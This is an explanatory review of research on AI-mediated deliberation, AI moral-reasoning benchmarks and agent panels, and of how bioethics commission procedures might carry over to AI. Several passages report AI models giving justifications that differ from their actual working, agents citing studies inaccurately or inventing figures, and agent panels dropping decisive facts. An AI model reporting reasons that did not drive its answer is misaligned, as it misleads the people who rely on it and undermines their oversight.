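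People who used the chatbot tended to change their minds while reflecting, whereas the others did so after talking to the group. This could mean that the chatbot users came to the group discussion better prepared. It also means that, if this was persuasion, more of it happened in private with a machine. An earlier tool avoided this worry by only suggesting how to phrase messages. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) found that the tool improved divisive political conversations without changing people's policy positions.

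### Steering

The charity experiment also showed that a facilitator can change what a group decides without changing how much its members agree. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioning facilitator than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Each budget was divided among three charities, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

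Parisi and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators they had 18 chances to find a difference. But they report that a difference this large would occur by luck less than one time in a thousand, so luck is an unlikely explanation even with 18 chances. The transcripts suggest that the difference arose because, when one person proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often repeated it in a summary, which made it look more official and gave the others a number to start from.

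Human chairs presumably steer groups too. The study had no human facilitators, so it can't show that AI steers groups more than a person would. But human chairs' habits vary from person to person, so their effects may partly cancel out across many groups. If one model facilitated a thousand meetings, the same habit could push all of them in the same direction.

Tessler and colleagues looked for steering by the Habermas Machine and found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side its statements favoured. This is reassuring about crude bias, but the test placed each statement on a single scale from disagreement to agreement. It would not detect a mediator that kept the balance of opinion intact but changed which reasons people were thinking about. A draft that always mentioned miscarriage first might do that in the embryo example.

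Participants can also steer a group by writing strategic contributions that sway an AI-drafted consensus, a problem studied in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026). Designers can steer it through their choice of what the system should maximise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the critic Palomo Hernández that such choices build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. For example, the developers of an earlier version of the Habermas Machine tried several rules for combining preferences, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person, which would give Carol something close to a veto.

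AI systems might also take part in deliberation as members of the group. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people and AI agents repeatedly describe the same abstract shape to random partners until they settled on common wording. When agents made up an eighth of the group, they mostly adapted to the humans. When they made up three-quarters, the group agreed just as strongly but adopted the agents' style of description, listing triangles and squares where people had compared the shape to things like a sitting rabbit. Nothing depended on the answer, so this is weak evidence about moral debate, but it does show that measuring how strongly a group agrees can miss whose ideas it adopted.

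### Would it work with thousands of people?

The main argument for AI mediation is scale. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, point out that citizens' assemblies usually have between 50 and 200 members, because each extra person needs facilitators, space and payment. With AI, adding a participant mostly takes more computing time. They want AI to help people reason, but never to reach conclusions for them.

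In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) begin their case with the American formula for allocating kidneys. They describe its revision as a success for public consultation, though it took 20 years. To speed up such consultations, they suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten. The Habermas Machine would write a statement for each group, combine the statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Anyone could inspect the statements at each stage.

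This is more transparent than giving a model 1,000 opinions at once, but it could lose the views of small minorities. If one person in ten held Carol's view, a typical group of ten would include one person who held it. That group's statement might give the view a sentence, the statement combining ten groups might give it a clause, and the final statement might leave it out. Enríquez and colleagues warn that language models' summaries already tend to underrepresent minority views. The Habermas Machine represented minorities better in groups of five, probably because they could criticise the draft. In a group of 1,000, somebody would have to make sure that these criticisms weren't lost too.

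Tessler and colleagues also recognise that seeking endorsement from a large group may produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Their small groups got informative statements, so blandness isn't inevitable. But the draft about Parliament shows that there is an incentive to be bland, and it gets stronger as a group becomes more diverse. Asking people to endorse a specific rule would help, because a statement that avoids the question wouldn't meet that requirement.

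A faster mediator does not give people more time either. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes letting AI agents deliberate on their behalf. That would remove people's own participation, which gives them a reason to accept the result.

Real-world use has been limited. In 2024 Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models to help about 140 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, submitted and voted on ideas for its future, and AI tools helped summarise the ideas. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), a paper on public consultations, describes systems like the Habermas Machine as hard to extend beyond controlled experiments. No bioethics commission or national citizens'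 assembly appears to have used such a system to write its conclusions.

### What people lose when they don't meet

Private mediation prevents anyone from dominating the conversation and lets Carol state her view without facing Asha, but it also means she never hears Asha describe her miscarriages. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the Habermas Machine "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants have no direct contact. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM essay on the experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

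The National Commission's monthly dinners may have helped its members take one another seriously. Tessler and colleagues accept that a purely digital process may build less trust and empathy, and say nobody knows whether this affects how long people keep accepting the result. This gap in the evidence matters a lot for a settlement that has to last decades. The chatbot that prepares people for a discussion looks safer in this respect, because they still have the discussion.

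People who haven't tried these systems are also wary of them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. The survey didn't test an actual system, and participants in the charity experiment liked the one they used. But people who took no part in the deliberation also have to accept a public decision, and they are more like the survey respondents. None of these experiments tested whether opponents outside the group would accept a decision reached with AI.

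### Were the questions moral, and were they new?

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary policy questions or from tasks with no moral content.

| Study | What people discussed | Moral? | New? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tessler and colleagues, 2024 | British policy, such as prisons, asylum and the minimum wage | Partly | No |
| Parisi and colleagues | How to divide money among charities | Yes | No |
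| Li and colleagues | American policy on public broadcasting, work requirements for public health insurance, and live facial recognition by police | Partly | Only facial recognition |
| Chen and colleagues | How to describe an abstract shape | No | Yes, but trivial |
| Córdova and colleagues | Which candidate to hire | No | No |

Some projects have come closer to bioethics. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews the programme and begins with a participant's advice to someone deciding whether to continue a pregnancy, which is to find help from someone "who will not push you into anything". The advice is kind, and people on both sides of the abortion debate might give it, but it doesn't help answer the moral question.

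The Habermas Machine didn't shift opinion on Brexit, which is probably the closest question in these experiments to a moral one on which people already hold firm, conflicting views. Nobody seems to have tested a question so new that people have little to guide them. The machine starts from people's existing opinions and can't check their facts. If five people gave it their opinions on stem-cell-based embryo models, most would be writing about something they had never heard of. They would need witnesses and time to learn before a mediator could do anything useful with their opinions.

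## Can AI systems reason well about new moral questions themselves?

If a moral question is so new that people have no opinions on it, an AI mediator has nothing to work with, but an AI system could reason about the question directly. To find out whether large language models do this well, researchers have to grade the models' moral reasoning without agreeing on the right conclusion.

### Marking the reasoning

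The most ambitious attempt is *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some are everyday, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system acting on its own must decide, for example, whether to bend reporting rules so that scarce medicine reaches sick children. Fifty-three people with a background in moral philosophy wrote the marking schemes. Each scheme has at least 20 criteria, such as whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, weighs them against one another and avoids harmful advice. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The schemes should reward good reasoning whichever conclusion it supports.

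The models of 2025 got mediocre marks. On average, the reasoning they wrote out before answering met 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harm, but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against one another. Models that were better at mathematics or coding weren't noticeably better at moral reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, failed to mention that students who rely on AI chess tutors may stop thinking for themselves and then do worse in tournaments.

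Expert philosophers didn't score highly either. The researchers asked them for good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. One group averaged 0.53 out of 1, and a second group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. Longer answers can meet more criteria, so these scores aren't fairly comparable with the models' scores, but they suggest that nobody should expect a perfect score.

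Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write a marking scheme for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. The schemes from three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the content of the philosophers' schemes, and models' schemes also raised many considerations the philosophers had left out. The paper then examined why models' ordinary answers scored lower. The benchmark's rules require each criterion to describe something most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria too specific to meet this requirement. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 71 to 89 out of 100.

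This is good evidence that the marking was partly responsible for the low scores. But after the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90. The test barely separates them, so we can learn little about either model from its score. The reanalysis does show that models can identify the considerations philosophers find relevant, but Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that criteria like these can't establish whether an argument is logically valid.

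Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* that tests of this kind also cover only the considerations their designers anticipated. For new questions, this weakness matters more than the previous one. A philosopher writing a marking scheme for embryo research in 1970 could easily have left out the argument about twins that later persuaded most of the Warnock Committee, and a system that raised it would then have received no credit for it.

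Kierans and colleagues also complain that most tests check whether a model shares people's values, not whether it can apply a principle to a case. Caring about harm, for example, settles very little about what to do, because one person who cares about it will add up the harm to everybody and another will refuse to use anyone merely as a means, whatever the total.

### Can a model defend its answer?

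Another approach is to cross-examine the model. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) put 200 ambiguous dilemmas to nine models. A judge model identified the type of argument behind each answer and asked the standard critical questions for that type. A model that argued from consequences, for instance, might have to explain how likely those consequences were. Two judge models then scored the replies on whether the claims were believable, relevant and strong enough to support the conclusion.

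Most of the models did well. Only 18 per cent of the defences failed on any criterion, and two of the nine models produced two-thirds of those failures. GPT-5.4 failed 1 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 55 per cent. Those two models were also the judges, which could have biased the scores, although GPT-5.4 marked Claude about as harshly as Claude marked itself. Under questioning, models rarely contradicted themselves outright. More often, they weakened their claims with "may" and "might". That can be an honest response to a hard moral question, but the scoring can't distinguish honest concessions from evasive ones.

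More troublingly, each model's working and the justification it then gave its audience relied on different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the working. The members of the National Commission also reached the same conclusion for different reasons, but anyone could ask them what their reasons were. An AI system might publish reasons that played little part in its reasoning, and outsiders can't check this when a company encrypts the working, as OpenAI does for GPT-5.4.

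Consistency also varies widely between models. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tested whether models keep to the same moral commitments across ethical schools of thought, and found contradiction rates from near zero to 78 per cent. A commission would therefore have to test the particular model it wanted to use.

### Blame without consequences

A model can also reason coherently to a conclusion that most people reject. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, gave 12 models stories about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has damaged his health, for example by drinking heavily, and Patient A has not. Models and people rated B's responsibility for his behaviour almost identically, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5.

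People and models disagreed about what should follow from it. About two-thirds of people gave the kidney to A. Models using extended reasoning did so only 9 per cent of the time, and other models did so 25 per cent of the time. Most of the models nearly always chose the recipient at random, and on average they rated it unfair to decide based on B's behaviour. The models were also much more lenient than people if B had had no way of learning about the risks.

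This isn't clearly a mistake. The theologians who argued in 1970 for choosing patients by lottery or queue might well have given the same answer as the models, and Hosseini and colleagues don't say which answer is right. They worry that a doctor who finds that a model's answer about responsibility matches their own will expect its answer about the kidney to match too. The result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to get a range of opinions from several companies' models, because most of them gave the same answer.

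These studies tested models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have since released stronger ones. The newer models probably make fewer errors of fact and logic, but there is less reason to expect them to move towards the public's view of who should get a kidney. In the healthcare study, letting a model reason for longer made it, if anything, more likely to choose at random.

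### An assistant instead of a judge

Philosophers disagree about how much moral thinking people should hand over to a machine. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) reviews proposals for an "artificial moral assistant". In the most ambitious version, the system decides what is right, and critics fear that people who relied on it would lose the ability to decide for themselves. A more modest version works out what a person's own principles require, which is little help if those principles are bad. A third version, the Socratic assistant, supplies considerations and arguments and leaves the decision to the person.

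Galatolo and colleagues favour something close to the Socratic version, provided it sets out its reasoning step by step. They tested openly available models on the kinds of reasoning such a system would need. The models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation when the premises don't settle the matter. This is a serious weakness on a new question, where there are few agreed rules to deduce an answer from.

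Even so, the Socratic role fits the evidence best. A model that can list most of what a philosopher would think of, and some things a philosopher would miss, could help a commission even if its members would never accept the model's verdict.

### Putting AI agents on a panel

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) describes ADEPT, a program in which panels of AI agents debate medical dilemmas. Each agent has a written description of its moral outlook, the questions it should ask and the arguments it should avoid. The agents make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in secret. All run on the same model, OpenAI's o3.

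In the trial, an English health system expected 58 patients who would need ventilators and had 32 machines. The agents had to choose one of four rules, of which three got votes:

- Reassign: patients with the best chance of survival get the ventilators, but doctors may move a machine to someone else if a patient gets worse.
- Tie-break lottery: the same ranking decides, with a lottery only for patients who tie for the last machine. Health workers and people from deprived areas get an extra ticket.
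- Keep: patients get ventilators by the same ranking and keep them for as long as treatment might help.

Zohny ran the debate twice, and replaced two of the six agents for the second one.

| Agent | First debate | Second debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability-rights advocate | Tie-break lottery | Tie-break lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassign | Tie-break lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassign | Tie-break lottery |
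| Virtue ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Keep |
| Catholic bioethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not present |
| Care ethicist | Tie-break lottery | Not present |
| Kantian | Not present | Keep |
| Legal adviser | Not present | Tie-break lottery |

The same rule won by four votes to two both times, but three of the four agents that took part in both debates changed their votes. Zohny thinks the legal adviser probably influenced the nurse and the consequentialist by arguing that no English authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient solely to give it to another. Unlike a human committee, an AI panel can meet again with different members and no memory of the first meeting, so repeated debates could show how far a recommendation depends on the panel's membership.

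Two debates aren't enough to show this. A language model's output varies between runs, so some of the agents might have changed their votes even if the panel had stayed the same. The quality of the arguments was also uneven. In the first debate, the consequentialist agent calculated that reassigning ventilators would save six to nine more patients than rules that didn't allow it. In the second, it quantified the harm from lost trust and lawsuits without any data, and opposed reassigning. The care ethicist agent cited studies inaccurately. Zohny recommends ADEPT for exploring and teaching ethics and does not want it to replace human judgement.

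### Consensus by design

ADEPT's agents never had to agree. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) tried four sets of rules for bringing agents to agreement. Three agents represented the person making a decision, the person most affected by it and a third party. They debated dilemmas such as whether to expose wrongdoing at a drug company.

| What the agents could do | Debates in which all three agreed |
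| --- | --- |
| Debate, then choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debate and propose actions of their own | 9% |
| Accept a moderator's draft, reject it or ask for changes | 0% |
| Accept or reject a new draft that dealt with those changes | 95% |

The 95 per cent figure is based on the 82 debates that reached a final vote, 78 of which ended in full agreement. Another 18 never reached the vote, so the rate across all 100 planned debates was 78 per cent.

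Some of this is ordinary bargaining. The moderator's last draft addressed nearly every change the agents had asked for, and people also accept a deal more readily once it meets their objections. But in the final vote, the agents could no longer ask for changes, which all of them had done in the previous round. The researchers could test how much that mattered by giving the agents a last draft that ignored their objections. If most still accepted it, the agreement would be worth very little.

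Human commissions also reach agreement partly through procedure, since somebody has to draft the text and choose when to vote. But commissioners have to defend the reports they sign to colleagues and live under the resulting rules. They can also refuse to sign, as H. Thomas Ballantine did over access to health care. An AI agent that represents a patient has nothing to lose by giving in. Cooper and Velásquez themselves warn that "procedural multistakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent".

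### What drops out of the discussion

Agents can also agree because they have stopped mentioning whatever made the question hard. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke the background of each case into short factual statements. They gave each agent some of these facts and a starting position, then let the agents talk for three rounds. The ethical cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers picked ones on which human judges had disagreed.

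By the last round, agents running on GPT-4.1 had stopped mentioning more than half of the important facts in the ethical cases, and as many as 72 per cent in cases drawn from the news. Newer models did better, with Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 omitting about 22 or 23 per cent in the ethical cases. The agents also converged on positions that depended heavily on the underlying model's leanings.

A fact that nobody repeats isn't necessarily forgotten. The researchers' labels for which facts were important also matched human checkers' judgements only about 77 per cent of the time. But a single detail can decide a moral case. Models in the kidney study, for example, judged a patient much less harshly if he couldn't have known the risks. If a panel stopped mentioning that detail, its members might well agree on a harsher verdict.

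### The arithmetic of eleven advisers

The mathematical case for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. Suppose eleven advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 92 per cent of the time, which is the chance that at least six of the eleven answer correctly.

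If one adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, a panel of eleven identical copies is also right 70 per cent of the time, because they all make the same mistakes. Real panels fall between identical copies and fully independent advisers. If the eleven acted as copies on half of the questions and independently on the rest, their majority would be right about 81 per cent of the time.

Panels of AI agents are probably more like the copies than they appear. Giving six agents different moral outlooks makes them argue differently, but they still share one model's knowledge and blind spots. Using models from several companies should help, though the kidney study suggests it may not help much. Human commissioners aren't fully independent either, since they read the same staff papers and often had a similar education, but they have at least lived different lives.

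The calculation also assumes that each adviser is right more often than not. If the eleven judged independently and each was right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right about 25 per cent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single adviser. Eleven respectable citizens of a slave-owning society might have been that unreliable about slavery.

A more basic assumption is that moral questions have right answers. If they don't, "right 70 per cent of the time" means nothing. A panel could still help find objections, and independence would still matter, because copies of the same model tend to overlook the same ones.

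### Can a model stand in for people?

One way to get real variety would be to have each agent imitate an actual person. Researchers who try to model people's moral judgements usually show them pairs of imaginary patients, ask which one should get a kidney, and fit a simple formula to their choices. The formula gives a weight to each feature of a patient, such as age, and predicts what the person would choose in other cases. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public to see whether such a formula matches how they actually think.

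In interviews about allocating kidneys, ten people treated some patient features in ways that a simple weight can't capture. For example, a person might ignore age unless a patient was very old. Some made hard choices easier by leaving features out. Four people changed their opinions during the interview, and six weren't confident in their judgements. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with a lot of human oversight.

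Twenty interviews are enough to show that the usual formulas leave something out, though not how common each habit is in the population. A language model can follow more complicated reasoning than a formula can, so it might handle thresholds and shortcuts. People who change their minds are a harder problem, because the researchers would have to decide which of their views the model should imitate. On a new question, nearly everyone might change their mind. A language model fitted to people's first answers about embryo models would reproduce opinions they might have dropped after talking to a biologist for an afternoon.

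### No answer key

A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody has yet understood, but Henselmans and colleagues note that real-life moral decisions have no answer key. Researchers use substitutes, such as philosophers' criteria, scores from other models or public opinion. All of these depend on somebody having already thought about the question or a very similar one, so they are weakest on new questions, where help from a machine would be most welcome.

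Old questions offer a partial test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1978 and ask it what scientists may do with an embryo in a dish. If it proposed a limit of about 14 days, that would show an impressive ability to predict what commissions later settled on, but not that the limit was right.

Some parts of an AI system's reasoning are easier to check. Experts can verify its facts and citations, and a critic can look for contradictions or steps that don't follow. These checks would have caught the care ethicist's faulty references and perhaps the consequentialist's unsupported sums. But two systems could pass all of them and still disagree about whether a model of a 20-day embryo deserves any protection.

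## Which commission procedures carry over to AI-assisted moral reasoning?

People who worry about AI often cite the Warnock Committee as a model. Verity Harding's *AI needs you* (2024) gives the committee a chapter, along with chapters on the space race and the internet. Harding, who used to run policy at Google DeepMind, rejects the familiar comparison between AI and the atomic bomb and looks for more hopeful precedents.

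The idea reached the House of Lords in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records the first debate, on 8 January, in which Baroness Harding of Winscombe (a Conservative peer, not the Harding mentioned earlier) praised the committee as a British answer to a technology that people both wanted and feared. She complained that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, studies what the models do but not what they should do. It reports that Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not take up her request. He said existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it, and doubted that one bill could cover everything.

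On 26 January she asked directly for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered by praising the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*. Three days later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath cited Warnock while calling for an international agreement on superintelligence, and Lord Tarassenko supported a commission. Lord Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee had recommended Warnock's approach eight years earlier. Westminster Brief's transcript shows that the minister did not mention the proposal in her reply.

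The peers were right that Warnock's committee set a limit before any laboratory could reach it, but the rest of their account oversimplifies the history. MPs backed a ban on embryo research seven months after the committee's report came out, although Baroness Harding said the committee had settled public opinion. Babies had been born through IVF before the committee first met, so it was responding to existing technology on much of its agenda.

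The British rule worked partly because every laboratory that keeps embryos needs a licence, but Britain doesn't require a licence to develop AI. The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, but only by agreement with the companies, and Lord Leong acknowledged that American companies supply most of the leading models. ControlAI, a campaign group that supported Lord Hunt's debate, wants governments to license advanced AI. Until they do, a Warnock committee for AI could agree on a good rule but have nobody to enforce it.

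The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles can do less for AI than they did for medicine. Doctors have a duty to put their patients first, a long professional tradition, and a licence they can lose. AI developers mostly answer to an employer, and no professional body can bar them from practising. *AI Ethics as Applied Ethics* (2022) describes an experiment that fits this view, in which software engineers who had read their profession's code of ethics made much the same decisions as those who hadn't. Casiraghi (2023) notes in *Anything new under the sun?* that medicine took decades to build its codes, review committees and licensing schemes, so AI may just need time.

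Casiraghi's main concern is that governments use ethics bodies to make their plans acceptable. In 1991, facing public resistance to agricultural biotechnology, the European Commission appointed a small group of ethics advisers. Green members of the European Parliament called the group "a tranquilizer pill for public opinion". Much later, the Commission's expert group on AI published draft guidelines with a section on "red lines", things developers should never build, but the final version did not include that section.

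Most of these objections apply to commissions about AI, such as Britain's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, an expert body that the medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up in September 2025 and that reported a year later. They apply less to a commission that uses AI to think about something else. If a commission on embryos used a language model, the HFEA would still license the laboratories and Parliament would still vote. Casiraghi's objection applies to both kinds of commission, and perhaps more to the second, because an official who wants an endorsement for a plan can get one from a chatbot in seconds.

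No bioethics commission is known to have relied on AI for moral reasoning. Any judgement about which procedures would carry over is therefore inferred from the commissions' history and from experiments designed for other purposes.

### Questions, facts and cases

A narrow mandate helped commissions finish, as when the government kept abortion out of the Warnock committee's mandate. For an AI system, the mandate is the question somebody types in. A model will answer a question of any breadth, so the person asking has to narrow it. That person also gains a lot of influence over the answer through the choice of wording, since "May scientists destroy four-week embryos?" and "May scientists use four-week embryos to study miscarriage?" could describe the same experiment.

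A human commission deliberates only once, so it can't find out how much its terms of reference shaped its conclusion. A model can answer 50 versions of a question in an afternoon, so the commission should check whether the model's recommendation changes with the wording before relying on it.

Commissions also tried to separate facts from values, so that members who disagreed about the embryo could at least agree on when the primitive streak appears. This is probably the easiest job to share with AI. A model can find studies that contradict a briefing paper, check the paper's citations and explain embryology to a lay member at any hour. An AI facilitator has already helped groups pool scattered facts about job candidates. But some words, such as "pre-embryo", mix facts and values. A model trained mainly on scientists' papers about embryology may use their vocabulary without anyone noticing,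 so people on both sides of the debate should read its briefings before the members do.

The National Commission often reasoned from cases, such as Piaget's harmless puzzles for children. AI could generate many cases and change one detail at a time, such as the child's age, the size of the needle, or whether the child says no. It could also point out when the commissioners' answers conflict. But this works only if the commissioners already agree about some cases, as they did about Piaget's puzzles. A model might predict that agreement correctly, but the commissioners would still have to confirm it.

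### Is an AI panel's variety real?

Commissions heard unexpected views because they consulted many kinds of people. On brain death, for example, two rabbis from the same university disagreed, and anti-abortion leaders supported the new statute.

The AI counterpart to a commission is a panel of agents, each with a written description of its outlook. An agent described as "Jewish" or "pro-life" might well miss disagreements within that tradition, because a short description tends to produce the most typical view. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by giving agents old disputes too obscure for the models to have memorised and counting how often the agents reproduce the disagreements within a tradition.

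In the kidney study, most of the models gave the same answer, which differed from the one most people gave. If models from different companies agree that much, one model playing six roles may offer less varied views than the number of roles suggests.

A commission could test whether assigned roles affect its AI panel's answers by giving the same six roles to models from three companies, for a total of 18 agents. If the Catholic agents mostly agree with one another across models, and the Kantian agents do too, the roles are affecting the answers. If all six agents on one model vote yes and all six on another vote no, the roles have changed only the style of argument. Agreement among the Catholic agents would show only that the models portray Catholic views similarly, and that portrayal may be inaccurate.

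Members also won support from people outside the commission. The Uniform Determination of Death Act passed easily in many states because the doctors' and lawyers' associations had given up their own drafts for it. A simulated medical association has no draft to give up and no members to persuade. So it makes sense to use AI agents to find objections, which are worth answering wherever they come from, but not to count the agents' votes.

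### Are the published reasons the real ones?

When a commission publishes its reasons, outsiders can attack its argument and legislators can see what new evidence might change the answer. The published reasons weren't always the ones that persuaded the members. Warnock defended a limit on embryo research that she didn't think was necessary, but people could question her about it, and did for decades.

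Language models easily produce reasons for their answers, but when researchers tested them, the reasons often didn't match how the models had reached those answers. A commission that published such a justification could mislead Parliament about what would change the conclusion.

Staff can test an AI system's reasons in a way that nobody could test Warnock's, because a human commissioner would remember being asked before and try to be consistent. Suppose a model recommends allowing an experiment and gives the benefit to patients as its reason. Staff put the question 100 times in separate sessions and get 90 yeses. They then remove the benefit from the description and ask another 100 times. If they still get 88 yeses, the benefit evidently isn't affecting the answer, since a gap of two could easily be chance. If changing the source of the tissue cuts the number to 30, they have found something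 that does.

This test shows which facts affect the answer, but not whether they should. It also works only for facts that somebody thinks to change. Still, it may be the one way in which an AI adviser could be easier to examine than a human one, provided the company lets outsiders run the same version of the model.

Published dissents need more care when AI drafts them. AI could write a strong minority report in minutes, but the losing side may not think it represents their views. The anti-abortion group LIFE thought even the Warnock Committee's human dissenters were feeble. The President's Council on Bioethics had each side write its own case. If a model drafts a dissent, the dissenters should at least keep the right to rewrite it.

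### Checkable rules and review dates

The 14-day rule was easy to enforce because it set a numerical limit. AI could help commissions write such rules by looking for cases a draft fails to cover, such as the cloned embryos that the 1990 Act's definition seemed to leave out. Scientists had cloned sheep from embryonic cells by 1990, and a system given their papers might have flagged the problem.

The Human Tissue Act 2004 has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover material that scientists make from human cells outside the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids*, a May 2026 report on lab-grown brain tissue, says the legislators had no reason to foresee such tissue. That may be too kind, since the same report cites work from 2001 in which scientists grew simple neural structures from human stem cells. A thorough search in 2004 might have found this work, but probably among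 many possibilities that came to nothing, and someone would still have had to choose which ones to legislate for.

Others should also be able to check how the commission itself uses AI. The commission could publish its questions, the drafts, and the exact version of the model so that a critic could repeat the work.

Review dates make it possible to revise a rule without waiting for a crisis. AI could make reviews easier by tracking new research between them, but parliament would still have to find time for any revision. Easier reviews could even do harm if they became too frequent. Companies release new AI models several times a year, and if a commission reconsidered its advice with each release, nobody could rely on it.

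If the advice changes at a scheduled review, the commission needs to know whether new scientific findings or a new model caused the change. It could give the old model the new facts and the new model the old facts. If the new model gives the new answer even with the old facts, no discovery has justified the change.

### Who answers for the result?

A vote by an accountable body has no AI counterpart, because voters can't remove a model the way they can remove an MP. AI can inform the vote but can't replace it.

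Responsibility can also get lost before a proposal reaches Parliament. If a recommendation turns out badly, the commissioners can blame the model, the company can blame the staff who wrote the questions, and the staff can say the commissioners approved everything. The best remedy is the old practice of having named people sign the report and defend all of it as their own. At 94, Warnock was still explaining her 14-day limit, in the interview that BioEdge excerpted. A company will probably have retired a model long before anyone wants to ask it about a 30-year-old rule. If the subject is AI itself, the company that trained the model also has an interest in the answer.

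Signatures on a report mean little if the people signing haven't made the decisions in it. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, warns that keeping a "human in the loop" can become superficial, with a person "nominally responsible" for what the system has in practice already decided. Its main concern is hospitals, but the risk would be at least as great for a commission that meets once a month to approve a fluent 200-page AI draft.

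Commissions had the problem of relying on someone else's reasoning before AI, notably with *Defining Death*, for which the staff did most of the thinking. But some of those staff later answered a questionnaire from Gray and said what they thought was wrong with the report, which an AI drafter won't do.

In the National Commission, members argued first and the staff drafted afterwards. The same order would probably help with AI. Members would write down their own views before seeing anything from the model, because people who start from a draft may not move far from it. This seems to have happened with the AI summaries in the charity experiment.

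A commission could also measure how closely its members read. Airports check that security staff are paying attention by mixing fake images of weapons in with the real luggage scans. Suppose a commission's secretary plants 20 errors in an AI draft, such as a misquoted study or a missing objection from a witness. The members find 12 of them, along with six real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the members are catching about 60 per cent, so the draft had about ten real errors and about four remain. If they find only two of the 20, the commission should not publish the report.

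Deleting an objection to see whether members notice would test their attention but not their judgement, because nobody can plant a moral error that every member would recognise as one. Still, members who miss the deletion have not weighed the objection.

### Lab-grown neural tissue

Neural organoids are balls of brain tissue that scientists grow from human stem cells to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. They have no blood supply, which limits them to a few millimetres across. Scientists broadly agree that no existing organoid can feel anything. But some respond to light when connected to retinal tissue, and researchers have joined several together to imitate connected brain regions. In 2022, human organoids transplanted into newborn rats influenced the animals' behaviour.

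No British regulator is clearly responsible for neural organoid research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' working group decided that a new law would be premature, and asked regulators, funders, tissue banks and neuroscientists to write guidance together. They agreed to do so in July 2026 (British Neuroscience Association, 2026), and the Council announced the resulting alliance on 29 October in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). The alliance's tasks are likely to include agreeing on what sentience, the capacity to feel, means in this tissue. It has announced no plan to use AI, so the division of work below is hypothetical.

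| Step | What AI could do | What people must keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Establish the facts | Track new experiments and find conflicting results | Neuroscientists judge which results to trust |
| Compare cases | Work out what each comparison would imply | Members decide which comparisons are apt |
| Find out what the public thinks | Prepare materials and sort comments | Patients, donors and others deliberate and say where they would draw lines |
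| Write the guidance | Draft it and look for experiments it misses | Named members choose the wording and sign |
| Apply it | Flag projects that need a closer look | An ethics committee decides |
| Change the law | Summarise what has changed since the last review | Parliament votes |

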